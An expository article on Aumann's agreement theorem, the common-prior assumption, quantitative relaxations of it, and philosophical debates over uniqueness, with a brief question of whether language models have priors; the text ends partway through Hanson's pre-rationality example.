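# The common-prior assumption in Bayesian agreement theorems, and whether it applies to systems with no well-defined prior

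## Aumann's model: states, information, priors and common knowledge

Aumann's agreement theorem, a result in probability theory and game theory, concerns when two people can openly hold different opinions. It applies to Bayesians, who assign numerical probabilities to claims and revise them by the rule of conditional probability when they learn something new. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two Bayesians start from the same probabilities, their conclusions cannot differ, even if they have learned different things, provided they know each other's conclusions in a particularly strong sense. Economists have used the result ever since. For instance, Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey used it in 1982 to show that speculative trade is impossible under similar conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001).

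The premise of shared starting probabilities is easy to overlook, but some reasoners may have no identifiable starting probabilities at all. A large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, will give a probability when asked, but it is far from obvious what distribution it began with, or whether there was one. Whether the theorem has any bearing on such a reasoner depends on what exactly the starting probabilities are in Aumann's model, where they cover more than the word "opinion" suggests.

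### States, events and information

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, starts with a state space, the set of all full descriptions of how the world might be, exactly one of which is true. An event is a set of states. Wei Dai (2009), in *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, reads each state as an entire possible history of the world, so the event "it rains in Paris tomorrow" is the set of all histories in which it does.

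Aumann's example has four states, a, b, c and d, and the event A = {a, d}. The true state is a, so A has happened, though neither agent can know this.

An information partition represents what an agent can find out. It divides the state space into non-overlapping cells that together cover the whole space. The agent learns which cell contains the true state and nothing more. Agent 1's cells are {a, b} and {c, d}, and agent 2's are {a, b, c} and {d}. At the true state, agent 1 learns that the state is a or b, and agent 2 learns that it is a, b or c. An agent knows that an event has happened when every state in the agent's cell belongs to the event. Both agents know that the state is not d, and agent 1 also knows that it is not c. Neither knows whether A has happened, because both agents' cells contain a, which belongs to A, and b, which does not.

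Cells of this kind describe a rather idealised knower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person's information forms a partition exactly when their knowledge obeys five axioms. These include that whatever they know is true, that they know what they know, and that they know what they do not know. Someone who has never thought of a possibility violates the last of these.

### Priors and posteriors

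A prior is a probability distribution over the state space from which an agent's later probabilities follow by conditioning on what the agent learns. In the example both agents have the same prior, 1/4 on each state. A posterior is an agent's probability for an event given the agent's information:

P(A | cell) = P(A and cell) / P(cell).

Dai describes the same operation as striking out every history that the evidence excludes and scaling up the probabilities of the rest proportionally until they sum to one. Agent 1 strikes out c and d, leaving a and b with probability 1/2 each, so its posterior for A is 1/2. Agent 2 strikes out only d, leaving a, b and c with probability 1/3 each, so its posterior for A is 1/3. The posteriors at the other states matter too, because neither agent can be sure what the other has struck out.

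| True state | In A? | Agent 1's cell | Agent 1's posterior for A | Agent 2's cell | Agent 2's posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | {a, b} | 1/2 | {a, b, c} | 1/3 |
| b | no | {a, b} | 1/2 | {a, b, c} | 1/3 |
| c | no | {c, d} | 1/2 | {a, b, c} | 1/3 |
| d | yes | {c, d} | 1/2 | {d} | 1 |

The common-prior assumption is that every agent in the model has the same prior distribution, called a common prior. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, wrote it as p1 = p2 = … = pn = p, where p1 is the first agent's prior, and so on. He added that the agents' current opinions can still differ. The two agents above, for example, have a common prior but posteriors of 1/2 and 1/3. Economists also call the assumption the Harsanyi doctrine, after John Harsanyi, who held that rational people's probabilities should differ only where their information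 does.

### Common knowledge and the theorem

An event is mutual knowledge when everyone knows it. It is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a class in which every student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. Once one of them says it aloud to the class, it becomes common knowledge.

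Aumann's definition uses a single set, so nobody has to check infinitely many levels of knowledge one at a time. One state is reachable from another if they are linked by a chain of states in which each neighbouring pair lies in the same cell of at least one agent's partition. The states reachable from the true state form the common-knowledge cell, which is the smallest event that contains the true state and is a union of cells in each agent's partition. An event is common knowledge exactly when it contains that whole cell.

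To find the cell, one pools both agents' cells and joins any two that overlap until none do. In the example, {a, b} merges into {a, b, c}. The cell {c, d} shares c with the result, so it merges too, giving the entire state space. The only event that is common knowledge between these two agents is therefore the trivial one that some state is true.

Aumann's theorem applies to two agents who have information partitions of the same state space and share a common prior. The prior must give positive probability to every non-empty overlap between a cell of agent 1 and a cell of agent 2, so that no posterior involves dividing by zero. Let A be any event. If it is common knowledge at the true state that agent 1's posterior for A is q1 and agent 2's is q2, then q1 = q2. Aumann published this "with some diffidence", since the proof is a few lines of averaging over the common-knowledge cell.

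The theorem does not require the agents to have the same evidence or to learn what the other's evidence was. They can also agree without having made full use of what they know between them. Suppose two people each see the toss of a different fair coin, and A is the event that the coins match. Each person's posterior for A is 1/2 whatever the coins show, and this is common knowledge from the outset. Their posteriors are equal, as the theorem requires, but either person would change theirs to 0 or 1 on seeing the other's coin.

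### Where the chain of knowledge breaks

In the four-state example, the agents have different posteriors even though each knows the other's. Agent 1 has narrowed the state to a or b, and agent 2's posterior is 1/3 in both. Agent 2 has narrowed it to a, b or c, and agent 1's posterior is 1/2 in all three. Aumann included the example to show that the theorem fails for people who merely know each other's posteriors.

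Common knowledge fails at the next level, and only for agent 2's posterior. Agent 1's posterior is common knowledge because it is 1/2 at every state. Agent 2's posterior is 1/3 at a, b and c, but at d agent 2 would be certain of A. Agent 1 knows that agent 2's posterior is 1/3, but agent 2 does not know that agent 1 knows this, because agent 2 cannot exclude c. If c were the true state, agent 1 would have learned {c, d} and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* spell out, would give even odds to agent 2's posterior being 1/3 or 1. State d is reachable from a through c, since a and c share a cell of agent 2's partition and c and d share a cell of agent 1's.

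Aumann explained in 1987 why d matters even though both agents know it to be false. Each agent has to begin by looking at the whole situation as an outside observer would. He has to consider even signals he knows he did not receive, because the others do not know which signal he received.

The agents can make their posteriors common knowledge by announcing them. If agent 2 announces 1/3, it becomes common knowledge that the state is not d. Agent 1 stays at 1/2, since a and b are both still possible, but if the state were c, agent 1 would now know it and give A probability 0. So when agent 1 announces 1/2, agent 2 can rule out c and moves from 1/3 to 1/2. The posteriors are now equal and common knowledge. Aumann took the theorem to imply that such exchanges continue until the two posteriors are equal.

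On Dai's reading of such exchanges, agent 2 revised its opinion because it inferred from agent 1's number what agent 1 must have seen, not out of respect for agent 1's opinion. That inference requires exact knowledge of agent 1's partition, and one mistake in a longer series of such inferences would make the later ones unreliable. Two people could more easily tell each other their evidence, and then no theorem would be needed to explain their agreement.

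### A prior covers what the agents learn

In Aumann's model, a prior is a probability distribution over states, and each state specifies everything that any agent may be uncertain about, including what each agent learns. The prior therefore covers more than an agent's initial opinion about the question at hand, such as a probability of 1/2 for A.

A second example in the 1976 paper shows the difference. Two people start with a uniform prior on the bias of a coin, toss it privately, and estimate the probability that the next toss comes up heads. If each has one toss, and one sees heads and the other tails, their posteriors are 2/3 and 1/3, and both move to 1/2 when they exchange these numbers. But suppose each may have several tosses and neither knows how many the other had. A posterior of 2/3 could then come from one head in one toss, three heads in four, or five heads in seven. A listener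 who has seen one tail and hears "2/3" should move to 1/2, 4/7 or 3/5 respectively. To choose among these, the listener needs probabilities for how many tosses the other person had, and the theorem applies only if the two people share a prior over the number of tosses as well as the coin's bias.

Aumann's model treats uncertainty about partitions the same way. One agent cannot be unsure of another's partition, because the full description of a state includes which other states each agent cannot tell apart from it. If agent 1 wonders whether agent 2 can recognise d, then the four states were incomplete descriptions. Each splits into one state in which agent 2 can recognise d and one in which agent 2 cannot, so the prior has to cover eight states. Aumann compared the finished list of states to a code book or dictionary, which anyone could write without knowing anything about the actual world.

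Aumann applied the same reasoning to the priors and concluded that each agent's prior must be common knowledge. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, objects that the usual motivation for a common prior does not support this conclusion. If rational people with the same evidence have the same beliefs, it follows that they share a prior, but not that they know which prior they share. Lederman constructs cases in which agents have a common prior and common knowledge of each other's posteriors and still disagree. Each case relaxes one of four things that Aumann's proof takes to be common knowledge: which prior is shared, that everyone updates by conditioning, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that people update only on truths. The theorem as stated above still holds, because it assumes a single prior and two partitions throughout the state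 space. Aumann's informal version, that "people with the same priors cannot agree to disagree", is stronger than what he proved.

### When priors differ or are missing

The rules of probability don't require two people to have the same prior. Suppose neither has any private information, and one gives event A a prior of 1/2 while the other gives it 9/10. They can tell each other these numbers, making them common knowledge, and still disagree without either having made a mistake in conditioning. Aumann acknowledged in 1987 that the common prior was the only part of his model that did not follow from the Bayesian approach itself.

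A separate difficulty is that some agents may not have a prior. A person or a machine can give a probability when asked without having a distribution over whole states, including everyone's information, from which that probability follows. Konigsberg observes in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?* that people often assume language models with overlapping training data share something like common priors, yet agents that run on these models routinely give different outputs for identical inputs. If the outputs are posteriors and the inputs are all the information the agents have, this cannot happen under a common prior in Aumann's framework, because conditioning the same prior on the same cell always yields the same posterior. Either the priors differ, or the agents have information beyond the visible input, or the outputs do not come from conditioning a prior.

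## Where the proof uses the common prior

In the proof of Aumann's theorem, common knowledge makes both agents' posteriors refer to the same set of states, and the common prior gives the agents the same probability distribution over that set. Repeating the proof with two different priors shows which step depends on the common prior.

### The proof with one prior and with two

Let P be the common-knowledge cell, p the common prior, and q1 and q2 the two agents' posteriors for the event A at the true state. If these posteriors are common knowledge, then agent 1's posterior is q1 and agent 2's is q2 at every state in P, and the rest of the proof is arithmetic.

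1. P is a union of agent 1's cells. Call them C1, C2, …, Ck.
2. Agent 1's posterior is q1 in each of these cells, so p(A and Cj) = q1 p(Cj) for every j.
3. The cells do not overlap and together make up P. Adding the k equations gives p(A and P) = q1 p(P).
4. P is also a union of agent 2's cells, and agent 2's posterior is q2 in each, so the same addition gives p(A and P) = q2 p(P).
5. Since p(P) is positive, dividing by it gives q1 = p(A | P) = q2.

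The first three steps concern only agent 1 and use the fact that an average of equal numbers is that same number, whatever the weights. Step 5 is the first to involve both agents, and it works because both sums must equal the same quantity, p(A and P).

If the agents have different priors, p1 and p2, steps 1 to 3 still yield p1(A | P) = q1, but step 4 yields p2(A | P) = q2. Both agents have averaged correctly over the same set of states, but under different distributions, so q1 and q2 need not be equal.

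The theorem therefore requires only that the two priors agree on the probability of A given P, p1(A | P) = p2(A | P), which is much weaker than a common prior. The priors may differ in any way outside P and in many ways inside it. Some later theorems replace the common prior with a condition of this kind, called local consistency.

In the example of the two people who each see a different coin, A is the event that the coins match. Agent 1 might think both coins are fair, while agent 2 thinks agent 1's coin is fair but agent 2's lands heads nine times in ten. Each sees their own coin and gives probability 1/2 to the other coin matching it. These posteriors are equal and common knowledge, although the agents' priors differ widely on how agent 2's coin will land.

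*Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* (Hellman 2007) proves a general version of this for two agents. Hellman uses the agents' posteriors to pick out a particular pair of priors. If the agents' expectations of some quantity are common knowledge, they differ by exactly as much as the two priors' expectations of it. So when those two priors give a quantity the same expectation, agents whose expectations of it are common knowledge must agree on it, even if their priors differ.

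### The coin with unequal priors

Aumann's example of two people who privately toss a coin of unknown bias turns out differently if their priors differ. Beta distributions are convenient priors here. Under a Beta(a, b) prior on the bias, the probability of heads is a/(a + b). Each head a person observes adds one to a, and each tail adds one to b. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1).

Suppose again that each agent sees one toss, and that agent 1 sees heads and agent 2 sees tails. With uniform priors, they report 2/3 and 1/3. Each agent can infer the other's toss from these reports, so both update to 1/2.

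Suppose instead that agent 2 begins with a Beta(8, 2) prior and that both priors are common knowledge. Agent 2 initially gives heads a probability of 8/10 and, after seeing tails, reports 8/11. Agent 1 knows that agent 2 would have reported 9/11 after seeing heads, and so infers the tail. Agent 2 infers agent 1's head from the report of 2/3, as before. Both agents now know both tosses, but agent 1 moves to 1/2 and agent 2 moves to 9/12, or 3/4.

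| | Before tossing | After own toss | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, uniform prior, sees heads | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Agent 2, uniform prior, sees tails | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Agent 2, Beta(8, 2) prior, sees tails | 4/5 | 8/11 | 3/4 |

The common-knowledge cell after the exchange contains exactly the states in which agent 1 tossed heads and agent 2 tossed tails. Given that cell, heads on the next toss has probability 1/2 under one prior and 3/4 under the other. These are the two unlinked equations from the proof.

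Further talk cannot bring these two people closer to agreement, because they have pooled all their evidence and neither has made a mistake. More tosses could. If they watched a hundred tosses together and saw fifty heads, their estimates would be 0.50 and 0.53. But they would have moved closer because of the new evidence, not because they exchanged opinions.

### Priors that nearly match

Economists have sometimes defended the common-prior assumption by arguing that a model without it could produce almost any outcome. In *Almost Common Priors*, Hellman answers that the size of open disagreement depends on how far the agents are from having a common prior, and he proposes a way to measure that distance.

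Hellman's measure starts from the agents' posteriors. Each agent has a set of priors that would yield its posteriors by conditioning, because a prior can divide its weight among the cells of the agent's partition in any proportions without changing the posteriors. For two agents, the prior distance is the gap between the closest pair of priors, one from each set. The gap is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two priors assign to each state. The prior distance lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 exactly when some distribution could serve as a prior for both agents.

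If the prior distance is δ, and it is common knowledge that the agents' posteriors for A are q1 and q2, then |q1 − q2| ≤ δ. This follows from the two-prior version of the proof. If P is the whole state space, as Hellman assumes for simplicity, the closest pair of priors must give A the probabilities q1 and q2, respectively. Half the sum of absolute differences between two distributions is also the most they can differ on any single event, so q1 and q2 differ by at most δ. For example, if the prior distance is 0.03, commonly known posteriors differ by at most three percentage points.

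Hellman illustrates the measure with eight states. Agent 1 starts with probability 1/9 on each of the first six and 1/6 on each of the last two. Agent 2 starts with 1/16 on each of the first four and 3/16 on each of the rest. These priors are far apart, since agent 1 gives the first four states a total probability of 4/9 and agent 2 gives them 1/4. Agent 1 then learns which of the cells {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8} holds the true state, and agent 2 learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or {5, 6, 7, 8}. Whichever cell an agent learns, it now gives equal probability to each state in that cell, as if both agents had started from a uniform prior of 1/8 on each state. The prior distance depends on all the priors the agents could have started from, not just their actual ones, so it is 0, and there is no event on which the two could openly disagree.

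Hellman also shows that the prior distance never grows as the agents' partitions become finer, and that it reaches 0 after a limited number of refinements. Hellman concludes that more information can never increase open disagreement, but this is true only of the distance over the whole state space. Suppose the two people with the uniform and Beta(8, 2) priors watch both tosses together and see two tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss go from 1/2 and 4/5 to 1/4 and 2/3, so the gap widens from 0.30 to 0.42. If the states record just these three tosses, the prior distance over the whole space falls from 0.37 to 0.08, because it now reflects the cell where the two people are closest, in which both tosses landed heads. Bounding disagreement at a particular state requires measuring the distance within the common-knowledge cell that contains it.

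### Knowledge that is nearly common

The other premise, common knowledge, can also be weakened by degrees. In 1989 the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet replaced it with common p-belief, where p is now a level of confidence, such as 0.95, and not a prior. Neeman (1996) sets out the definition in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*. An agent p-believes an event when the agent's posterior for it is at least p. An event is evident p-belief if, whenever it happens, every agent p-believes that it has. Something is common p-belief when an evident p-belief event has happened that makes every agent p-believe it.

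Monderer and Samet proved that if two agents have a common prior and their posteriors for an event are common p-belief, the posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman halved this bound to 1 − p. With p = 0.95, the posteriors differ by at most five percentage points.

Neeman's proof follows Aumann's until the averaging, where the two agents average over overlapping sets of states instead of the same set. The overlap has at least a fraction p of each set's probability. Let m be the probability of the event given the overlap. Whatever the event's probability in the rest of an agent's set, that agent's posterior must lie between pm and pm + (1 − p). Since both posteriors lie in this interval, they are at most 1 − p apart. The common prior is still essential because it makes m the same for both agents.

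An example with three states shows that no smaller bound holds. For p = 0.9, the common prior gives states 1, 2 and 3 probabilities 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11. Agent 1's cells are {1, 2} and {3}, agent 2's are {1} and {2, 3}, and the event is {1, 2}. If the true state is 2, agent 1 is certain of the event and agent 2 gives it probability 0.9. Each agent also gives state 2 probability 0.9, so these posteriors are common 0.9-belief, and they differ by 0.1, the most the bound allows.

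Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, separate two ways of falling short of common knowledge. For an event B, δ is how far B is from being a union of an agent's cells, as a fraction of B's probability, and ε is the fraction of B in which the thing supposedly known is false. If 3δ + 2ε ≤ 1, the agents' posteriors differ by at most (2δ + ε)/(1 + δ). When both are 0.02, for instance, the limit is just under six percentage points. The definition also works for continuous state spaces, where an exact posterior such as 0.37 usually has probability zero and so cannot be known in this sense.

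Pawlowitsch and colleagues therefore state their theorem for ranges of posteriors. If it is common knowledge that one agent's posterior lies between 20% and 40%, it cannot also be common knowledge that the other's lies between 60% and 80%. The ranges must overlap because, by the same averaging step, p(A | P) is an average of numbers in the first range and also of numbers in the second, so it lies in both.

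These results concern beliefs that are slightly less than certain but still run through every level of "everyone believes that everyone believes". Stopping at a finite level weakens the agreement result far more. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, starts with two people who have no private information and no common prior, one of whom openly gives an event probability 2/3 and the other 1/3. For any finite number of levels N, Lipman then constructs a model with a common prior in which two people also hold posteriors of 2/3 and 1/3, know each other's posteriors, know that the other knows, and so on up to level N.

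The construction turns the difference of opinion into a difference of information. Lipman makes many equally likely copies of the state in which the event happens and of the state in which it does not. Most of agent 1's cells contain two copies in which the event happens and one in which it does not, which gives a posterior of 2/3. Most of agent 2's cells contain one copy in which it happens and two in which it does not, which gives 1/3. Agent 1 runs out of copies in which the event happens, and the remaining copies form one last cell, in which agent 1's posterior is 0. Agent 2 similarly has a last cell in which the posterior is 1. If the true state is far enough from these last cells, the agents have to go through more than N levels of reasoning about each other before the last cells matter.

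Lipman proves that in finite models, a common prior requires only that the agents' priors rule out the same states, at any finite level. Two people who disagree and have checked each other's opinions to the tenth level may therefore still have a common prior. Neeman's bound still applies to Lipman's model. The posteriors there differ by 1/3, so they cannot be common p-belief for any p above 2/3, however many levels of knowledge the agents have.

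### A shared prior that the agents do not know they share

In the proof, p appears in the equation for every cell in P, including cells that neither agent thinks possible. The agents must therefore have the same prior, and condition on it, at every state in P, not just the true one. Since P is the common-knowledge cell, it must be common knowledge that they have the same prior and that they condition on it. These are two of the four assumptions that Lederman relaxes.

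One of Lederman's counterexamples has two agents, Evens and Odds, and six states. Evens has a uniform prior at every state and learns which of {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} contains the true state. Odds learns whether the true state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. At states 1, 2 and 3, Odds has the same uniform prior as Evens. At states 4, 5 and 6, Odds has a prior that gives 4/9 to state 5 and 1/9 to each of the others. The true state is 1, and A is the event {2, 4, 6}.

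Evens's posterior for A is 1/2 in every cell, since each contains one even and one odd number. Odds's posterior is 1/3 in {1, 2, 3}, and in {4, 5, 6} it is 2/9 divided by 6/9, which is also 1/3. Each agent's posterior is the same at all six states, so both posteriors are common knowledge. Yet at the true state the agents have the same prior, and both have conditioned on it correctly.

Both also know that they have the same prior, but Odds does not know that Evens knows this. Odds cannot rule out state 3, and at state 3 Evens could not rule out state 4, where Odds would have the other prior. The addition in step 4 of the proof fails for Odds because the equation for {1, 2, 3} holds under the uniform prior and the equation for {4, 5, 6} holds under the other one. If Odds had kept the uniform prior in every state, Odds's posterior would have been 2/3 in {4, 5, 6} and would no longer have been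 common knowledge.

Common knowledge that the agents share some prior is not enough to rule out disagreement. In another of Lederman's examples, two agents share a prior at every state, but that prior varies from state to state, and it is common knowledge that their posteriors are 2/3 and 1/2. Lederman adds that such agents can both know which prior they share, know that they both know it, and so on to any finite number of levels, and still disagree.

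Conditioning raises the same problem. Lederman describes two agents, Arnheim and Diotima, who have common knowledge of a uniform prior over six states. Arnheim always updates it by conditioning. Diotima does so at states 1 and 2, but at the other four states she would give state 6 probability 1/2 and states 3, 4 and 5 probability 1/6 each. The true state is 1, so Diotima has conditioned correctly. Even so, it is common knowledge that Arnheim gives the event {1, 6} probability 1/3 and that Diotima gives it 1/2.

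The averaging argument also limits the size of these disagreements. Suppose agent 1 conditions p correctly throughout P, but agent 2 has a different prior, or fails to condition, in some of agent 2's cells. Let η be the probability of those cells given P. The first three steps of the proof still give p(A | P) = q1. In the remaining cells agent 2 conditions p correctly, so the probability of A given those cells is q2. Hence q1 is an average of q2 and some other probability, with weights 1 − η and η, and the two posteriors can differ by at most η. η is 1/2 for Odds and 2/3 for Diotima, and the actual gap is 1/6 in both cases. If both agents might deviate, the limit is the sum of their values of η.

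Lederman's examples therefore produce a substantial disagreement only if there is a substantial chance of a different prior or of faulty updating. If the shared prior assigns a 1% chance to either of these happening within the common-knowledge cell, the posteriors can differ by at most one percentage point. As with Lipman's agents, a low probability of a discrepancy limits disagreement, but extra levels of knowledge do not.

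The examples are a bigger problem for arguments that infer different priors from continued disagreement between careful people who know each other's opinions. Lederman shows that this inference fails, because such people may share a prior and merely be unsure of one another. The doubt may even be about ordinary mistakes. In Lederman's simplest case, there are two equally likely states. One agent is certain of the second state whichever is true, and the other agent thinks both are possible. If the second state is true, neither agent believes anything false, but they still openly give it probabilities of 1 and 1/2, because the second agent has to allow that the first might be wrong.

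## Whether rational agents must share a prior

Some people who disagree openly have different priors. The rules of probability allow this, so the claim that rational people must share a prior needs a further argument.

### Harsanyi's argument

As Aumann reported in 1976, Harsanyi argued that differences between rational people's probabilities must come entirely from differences in their information. If two people have had exactly the same information all their lives, but one gives a claim probability 1/2 and the other 9/10, nothing either has learned explains the gap, so Harsanyi concluded that it has no rational basis. Two rational people with no information at all would therefore have the same distribution, which is a common prior.

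No two people have had exactly the same information, especially if "information" includes experience, upbringing and genetic makeup, as Aumann allowed in 1987. This makes the common-prior assumption hard to refute by pointing to people who disagree. But a gene is information about a question only if the prior connects the gene with the answer. Suppose a gene for optimism is equally common whether or not a new drug works. Conditioning on having the gene then does not change the probability that the drug works. Under a common prior, an optimist who assigns a higher probability because of the gene has made a mistake.

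Aumann acknowledged that the agreement theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, because people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily" about probabilities. He thought the evidence inconclusive because such people may suspect each other of ignoring unwelcome information or of systematic biases, like those that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had documented. Aumann also observed that much work on reconciling experts' probabilities seems to assume Harsanyi's view. It makes sense for experts to revise their estimates after seeing one another's if they are indirectly exchanging information, but not if the estimates differ because of innate differences in priors. The use of such methods doesn't show that this assumption is correct.

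Aumann replied in 1998 to the economist Faruk Gul's objection that the prior stage has no meaning. He proved that a common prior exists if people with the same information always have the same probabilities and everyone updates by conditioning. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls this defence tautological, because the premise about people with the same information already states the common-prior assumption. Harsanyi's original argument has the same weakness, since anyone who thinks that reasonable people can start from different opinions will deny that only different information can justify different opinions.

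### Personal tastes and impersonal probabilities

In the standard theory of rational choice, published by Leonard Savage in 1954, a person's utilities and probabilities both come from that person's own preferences. Economists rarely require people to have the same tastes, but they have gone on giving everyone in a model the same prior. *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (Morris, 1995) takes up the question of why they treat the two differently, which Aumann had raised in 1987.

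Aumann argued that probabilities differ from tastes because people seek unbiased probabilities and consult experts about them, but can't sensibly ask for unbiased tastes or consult an expert about what to like. This shows that some probabilities are better than others, but not that only one is best. People usually consult experts for their additional information, rather than for a better prior.

Savage's theory gives no reason why rational agents must share a prior. According to *Rationality of Belief*, economics and decision theory define rational beliefs by internal consistency alone, just as they define rational preferences. On that definition, probabilities of 1/2 and 9/10 for the same event can be equally rational. Even near-certainty that fleas sing is rational if it is consistent with the person's other probabilities. *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* recounts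 a similar point about games by the statistician Joseph Kadane and the public-policy scholar Patrick Larkey. They argued that Bayesian rationality requires players to maximise expected utility given their probabilities for others' moves, but doesn't specify how to arrive at those probabilities.

Some defenders of common priors try to derive them from consistency by applying the Dutch book argument to groups. If one person gives an event probability 2/3 and another gives it 1/3, a bookmaker can sell the first person a ticket for 66 cents that pays $1 if the event happens, and buy an identical ticket from the second for 34 cents. The bookmaker makes 32 cents whatever happens. The pair together is certain to lose that amount, but neither person faces a certain loss, and each has made a bet that is favourable by their own probabilities. The argument works only if the two have some reason to pool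 their money and act as a single agent.

According to Hédoin, Morris argues that most justifications for common priors are pragmatic. Economists worry that if priors can vary freely, some choice of priors will explain anything. Mailath and Samuelson (2019), in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, write that models with different priors impose "virtually no discipline" on how one agent's beliefs relate to another's. Aumann illustrated the problem in 1987 with a zero-sum game in which the first player wins 1 if both play soundly. Both players also have risky options. If both choose these, the first player wins 9 if their choices match and loses 9 if they do not. If the first player thinks a match has probability 2/3 and the second thinks it has probability 1/3, each expects to win 3, so both take the risk even though only one can win.

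The same complaint applies to tastes. An economist who can choose everyone's utility function can also explain almost anything, yet economists don't conclude that everyone has the same utilities. Hédoin therefore considers it arbitrary to let utilities vary but not priors. Redescribing different probabilities as different utilities gives no reason to prefer a common prior either. Expected utility multiplies the two together, so someone who declines fire insurance may think a fire unlikely or may not much mind losing the house. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, the economist Robin Hanson notes that one could rescale everyone's utilities to make their probabilities either match or differ.

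Hellman credits Morris with helping to show that even without common priors, it is false that "anything can happen". For example, in a companion paper, *Speculative Investor Behavior and Learning*, Morris (1995) predicts that if traders have different but reasonable priors about an asset's dividends, its price will include a speculative premium while they are still learning.

Suppose an asset pays $1 or nothing tomorrow, and $1 or nothing the day after, with the same unknown chance each day. One trader has a uniform prior over this chance, and another has a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior, which statisticians also use to represent ignorance. Both expect to receive $1 in total. If the first payment arrives, the trader with the uniform prior will value the second at 67 cents and the other trader will value it at 75. If it does not arrive, they will value the second at 33 and 25 cents. Whoever owns the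 asset can hope to sell it whenever the other trader values it more. The higher valuations average 54 cents, and the first payment is worth 50 cents on average, so the asset is worth $1.04 today to either trader, a premium of 4 cents over the payments they expect. With a common prior, the premium would disappear. Morris uses this mechanism to explain a puzzle about the pricing of newly listed shares.

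Morris also considered what may be the most compelling argument against common priors. According to Lederman, Morris reasoned that people with common priors could never disagree publicly, yet seemingly rational people often do. Lederman's examples of open disagreement under a shared prior weaken this argument, but they give no reason to think that people share a prior.

### Whether evidence permits more than one opinion

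Philosophers have a parallel dispute about whether the same evidence can reasonably lead people to different opinions. According to the Uniqueness Thesis, any body of evidence permits only one fully rational attitude toward each proposition. Lederman formulates a Bayesian version in which a rational person's probabilities all come from conditioning a single prior, the same for everyone, on that person's total evidence. This is close to Harsanyi's view. Hédoin reports that Harsanyi hoped to identify the right prior through criteria such as simplicity and indifference between alternatives.

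Roger White and Richard Feldman are among the thesis's main defenders. White argued in 2005 that denying it makes belief arbitrary. If the evidence permitted a juror to believe the defendant either guilty or innocent, the juror might as well take a pill that produced one of these beliefs at random, since either would be rational.

Critics of the thesis, such as Gideon Rosen, Thomas Kelly and Miriam Schoenfield, think that some bodies of evidence permit more than one rational opinion. Kelly argues that people can reasonably differ in how much they care about believing truths and avoiding errors. Schoenfield replies to White that people regard their own standards for assessing evidence as a better guide to the truth than the alternatives. The juror therefore has a reason to weigh the evidence instead of taking the pill, even if another juror could rationally use other standards.

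The two traders show how hard it is to identify a unique prior. Both were trying to represent complete ignorance, but after one payment their probabilities were 2/3 and 3/4. In later work, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to construct universal principles that would settle such cases, but most philosophers think the project failed. Defenders of uniqueness can reply that there may be a right answer even if nobody has a formula for it. But Aumann's proof requires the agents to have common knowledge of which prior they share, so a right answer that nobody can identify would be of little use there.

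Hédoin argues that the difficulty is greater for human behaviour than for coins and lotteries. Suppose Ann wants to predict what Bob will do, and Bob's choice depends on what he expects her to do. Even if there were accepted criteria for choosing a prior, Ann could rely on them only if she thought Bob did too. The economist Herbert Gintis accordingly treats common priors as a product of common culture, which goes beyond what individual rationality requires. A unique prior could in principle cover Bob's habits of reasoning too, so Hédoin's argument counts more against simple criteria such as indifference than against the idea of a unique prior.

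Aumann's theorem also serves as a premise in an argument against uniqueness. If rational people must share a prior, and people with a shared prior cannot openly disagree, then scientists who have debated a theory for decades, or jurors who have deliberated at length, must be irrational if they still disagree. Lederman finds it hard to say who would be rational if these people were not. The argument also counts against weaker claims, such as that scientists with similar training share a prior about their own field. One can defend uniqueness by denying that the scientists have common knowledge of one another's opinions, but Lederman prefers the defence that they share a prior and are unsure of one another.

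### Hanson's argument from the origins of priors

Schoenfield's jurors trust their own standards, but they presumably got them from some combination of genes and upbringing. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, asks what a person can consistently believe about that process. His answer provides an argument for common priors that does not assume that the same evidence requires the same opinion.

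In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson is motivated by the idea that some origins discredit a prior. If you learned that someone had put a probe into your brain a few minutes ago and randomly changed your prior, you would probably want to change it back. Aumann's model cannot represent this idea, because each agent's prior does not vary across states, so no agent can assign a probability to having had a different one.

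Hanson therefore enlarges the state space. Each state in the larger space, called a pre-state, combines an ordinary state with a list of the agents' priors. An agent's pre-prior is a probability distribution over these pre-states. It represents what the agent thinks would have been reasonable to believe before anyone knew who would get which prior. No one needs to have actually held such beliefs, and different agents can have different pre-priors.

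The argument depends on a condition that Hanson calls pre-rationality. If qi is agent i's pre-prior and p1, …, pn are the priors that nature assigns to the n agents, then for every event E,

qi(E | p1, …, pn) = pi(E).

This means that the agent's prior must equal the pre-prior updated on which priors everyone received. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes this as treating the details of one's own creation as an update.

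Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is open, and therefore infinite, or closed. Suppose astronomer 1 has a prior probability of 0.8 that the universe is open, and astronomer 2 has a prior probability of 0.3. For simplicity, suppose also that the only other possibility was for their priors to be swapped, and that both astronomers consider the two assignments equally likely.

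1. Astronomer 1's prior is 0.8, so by pre-rationality astronomer 1's pre-prior gives an open universe probability 0.8 on the actual assignment.
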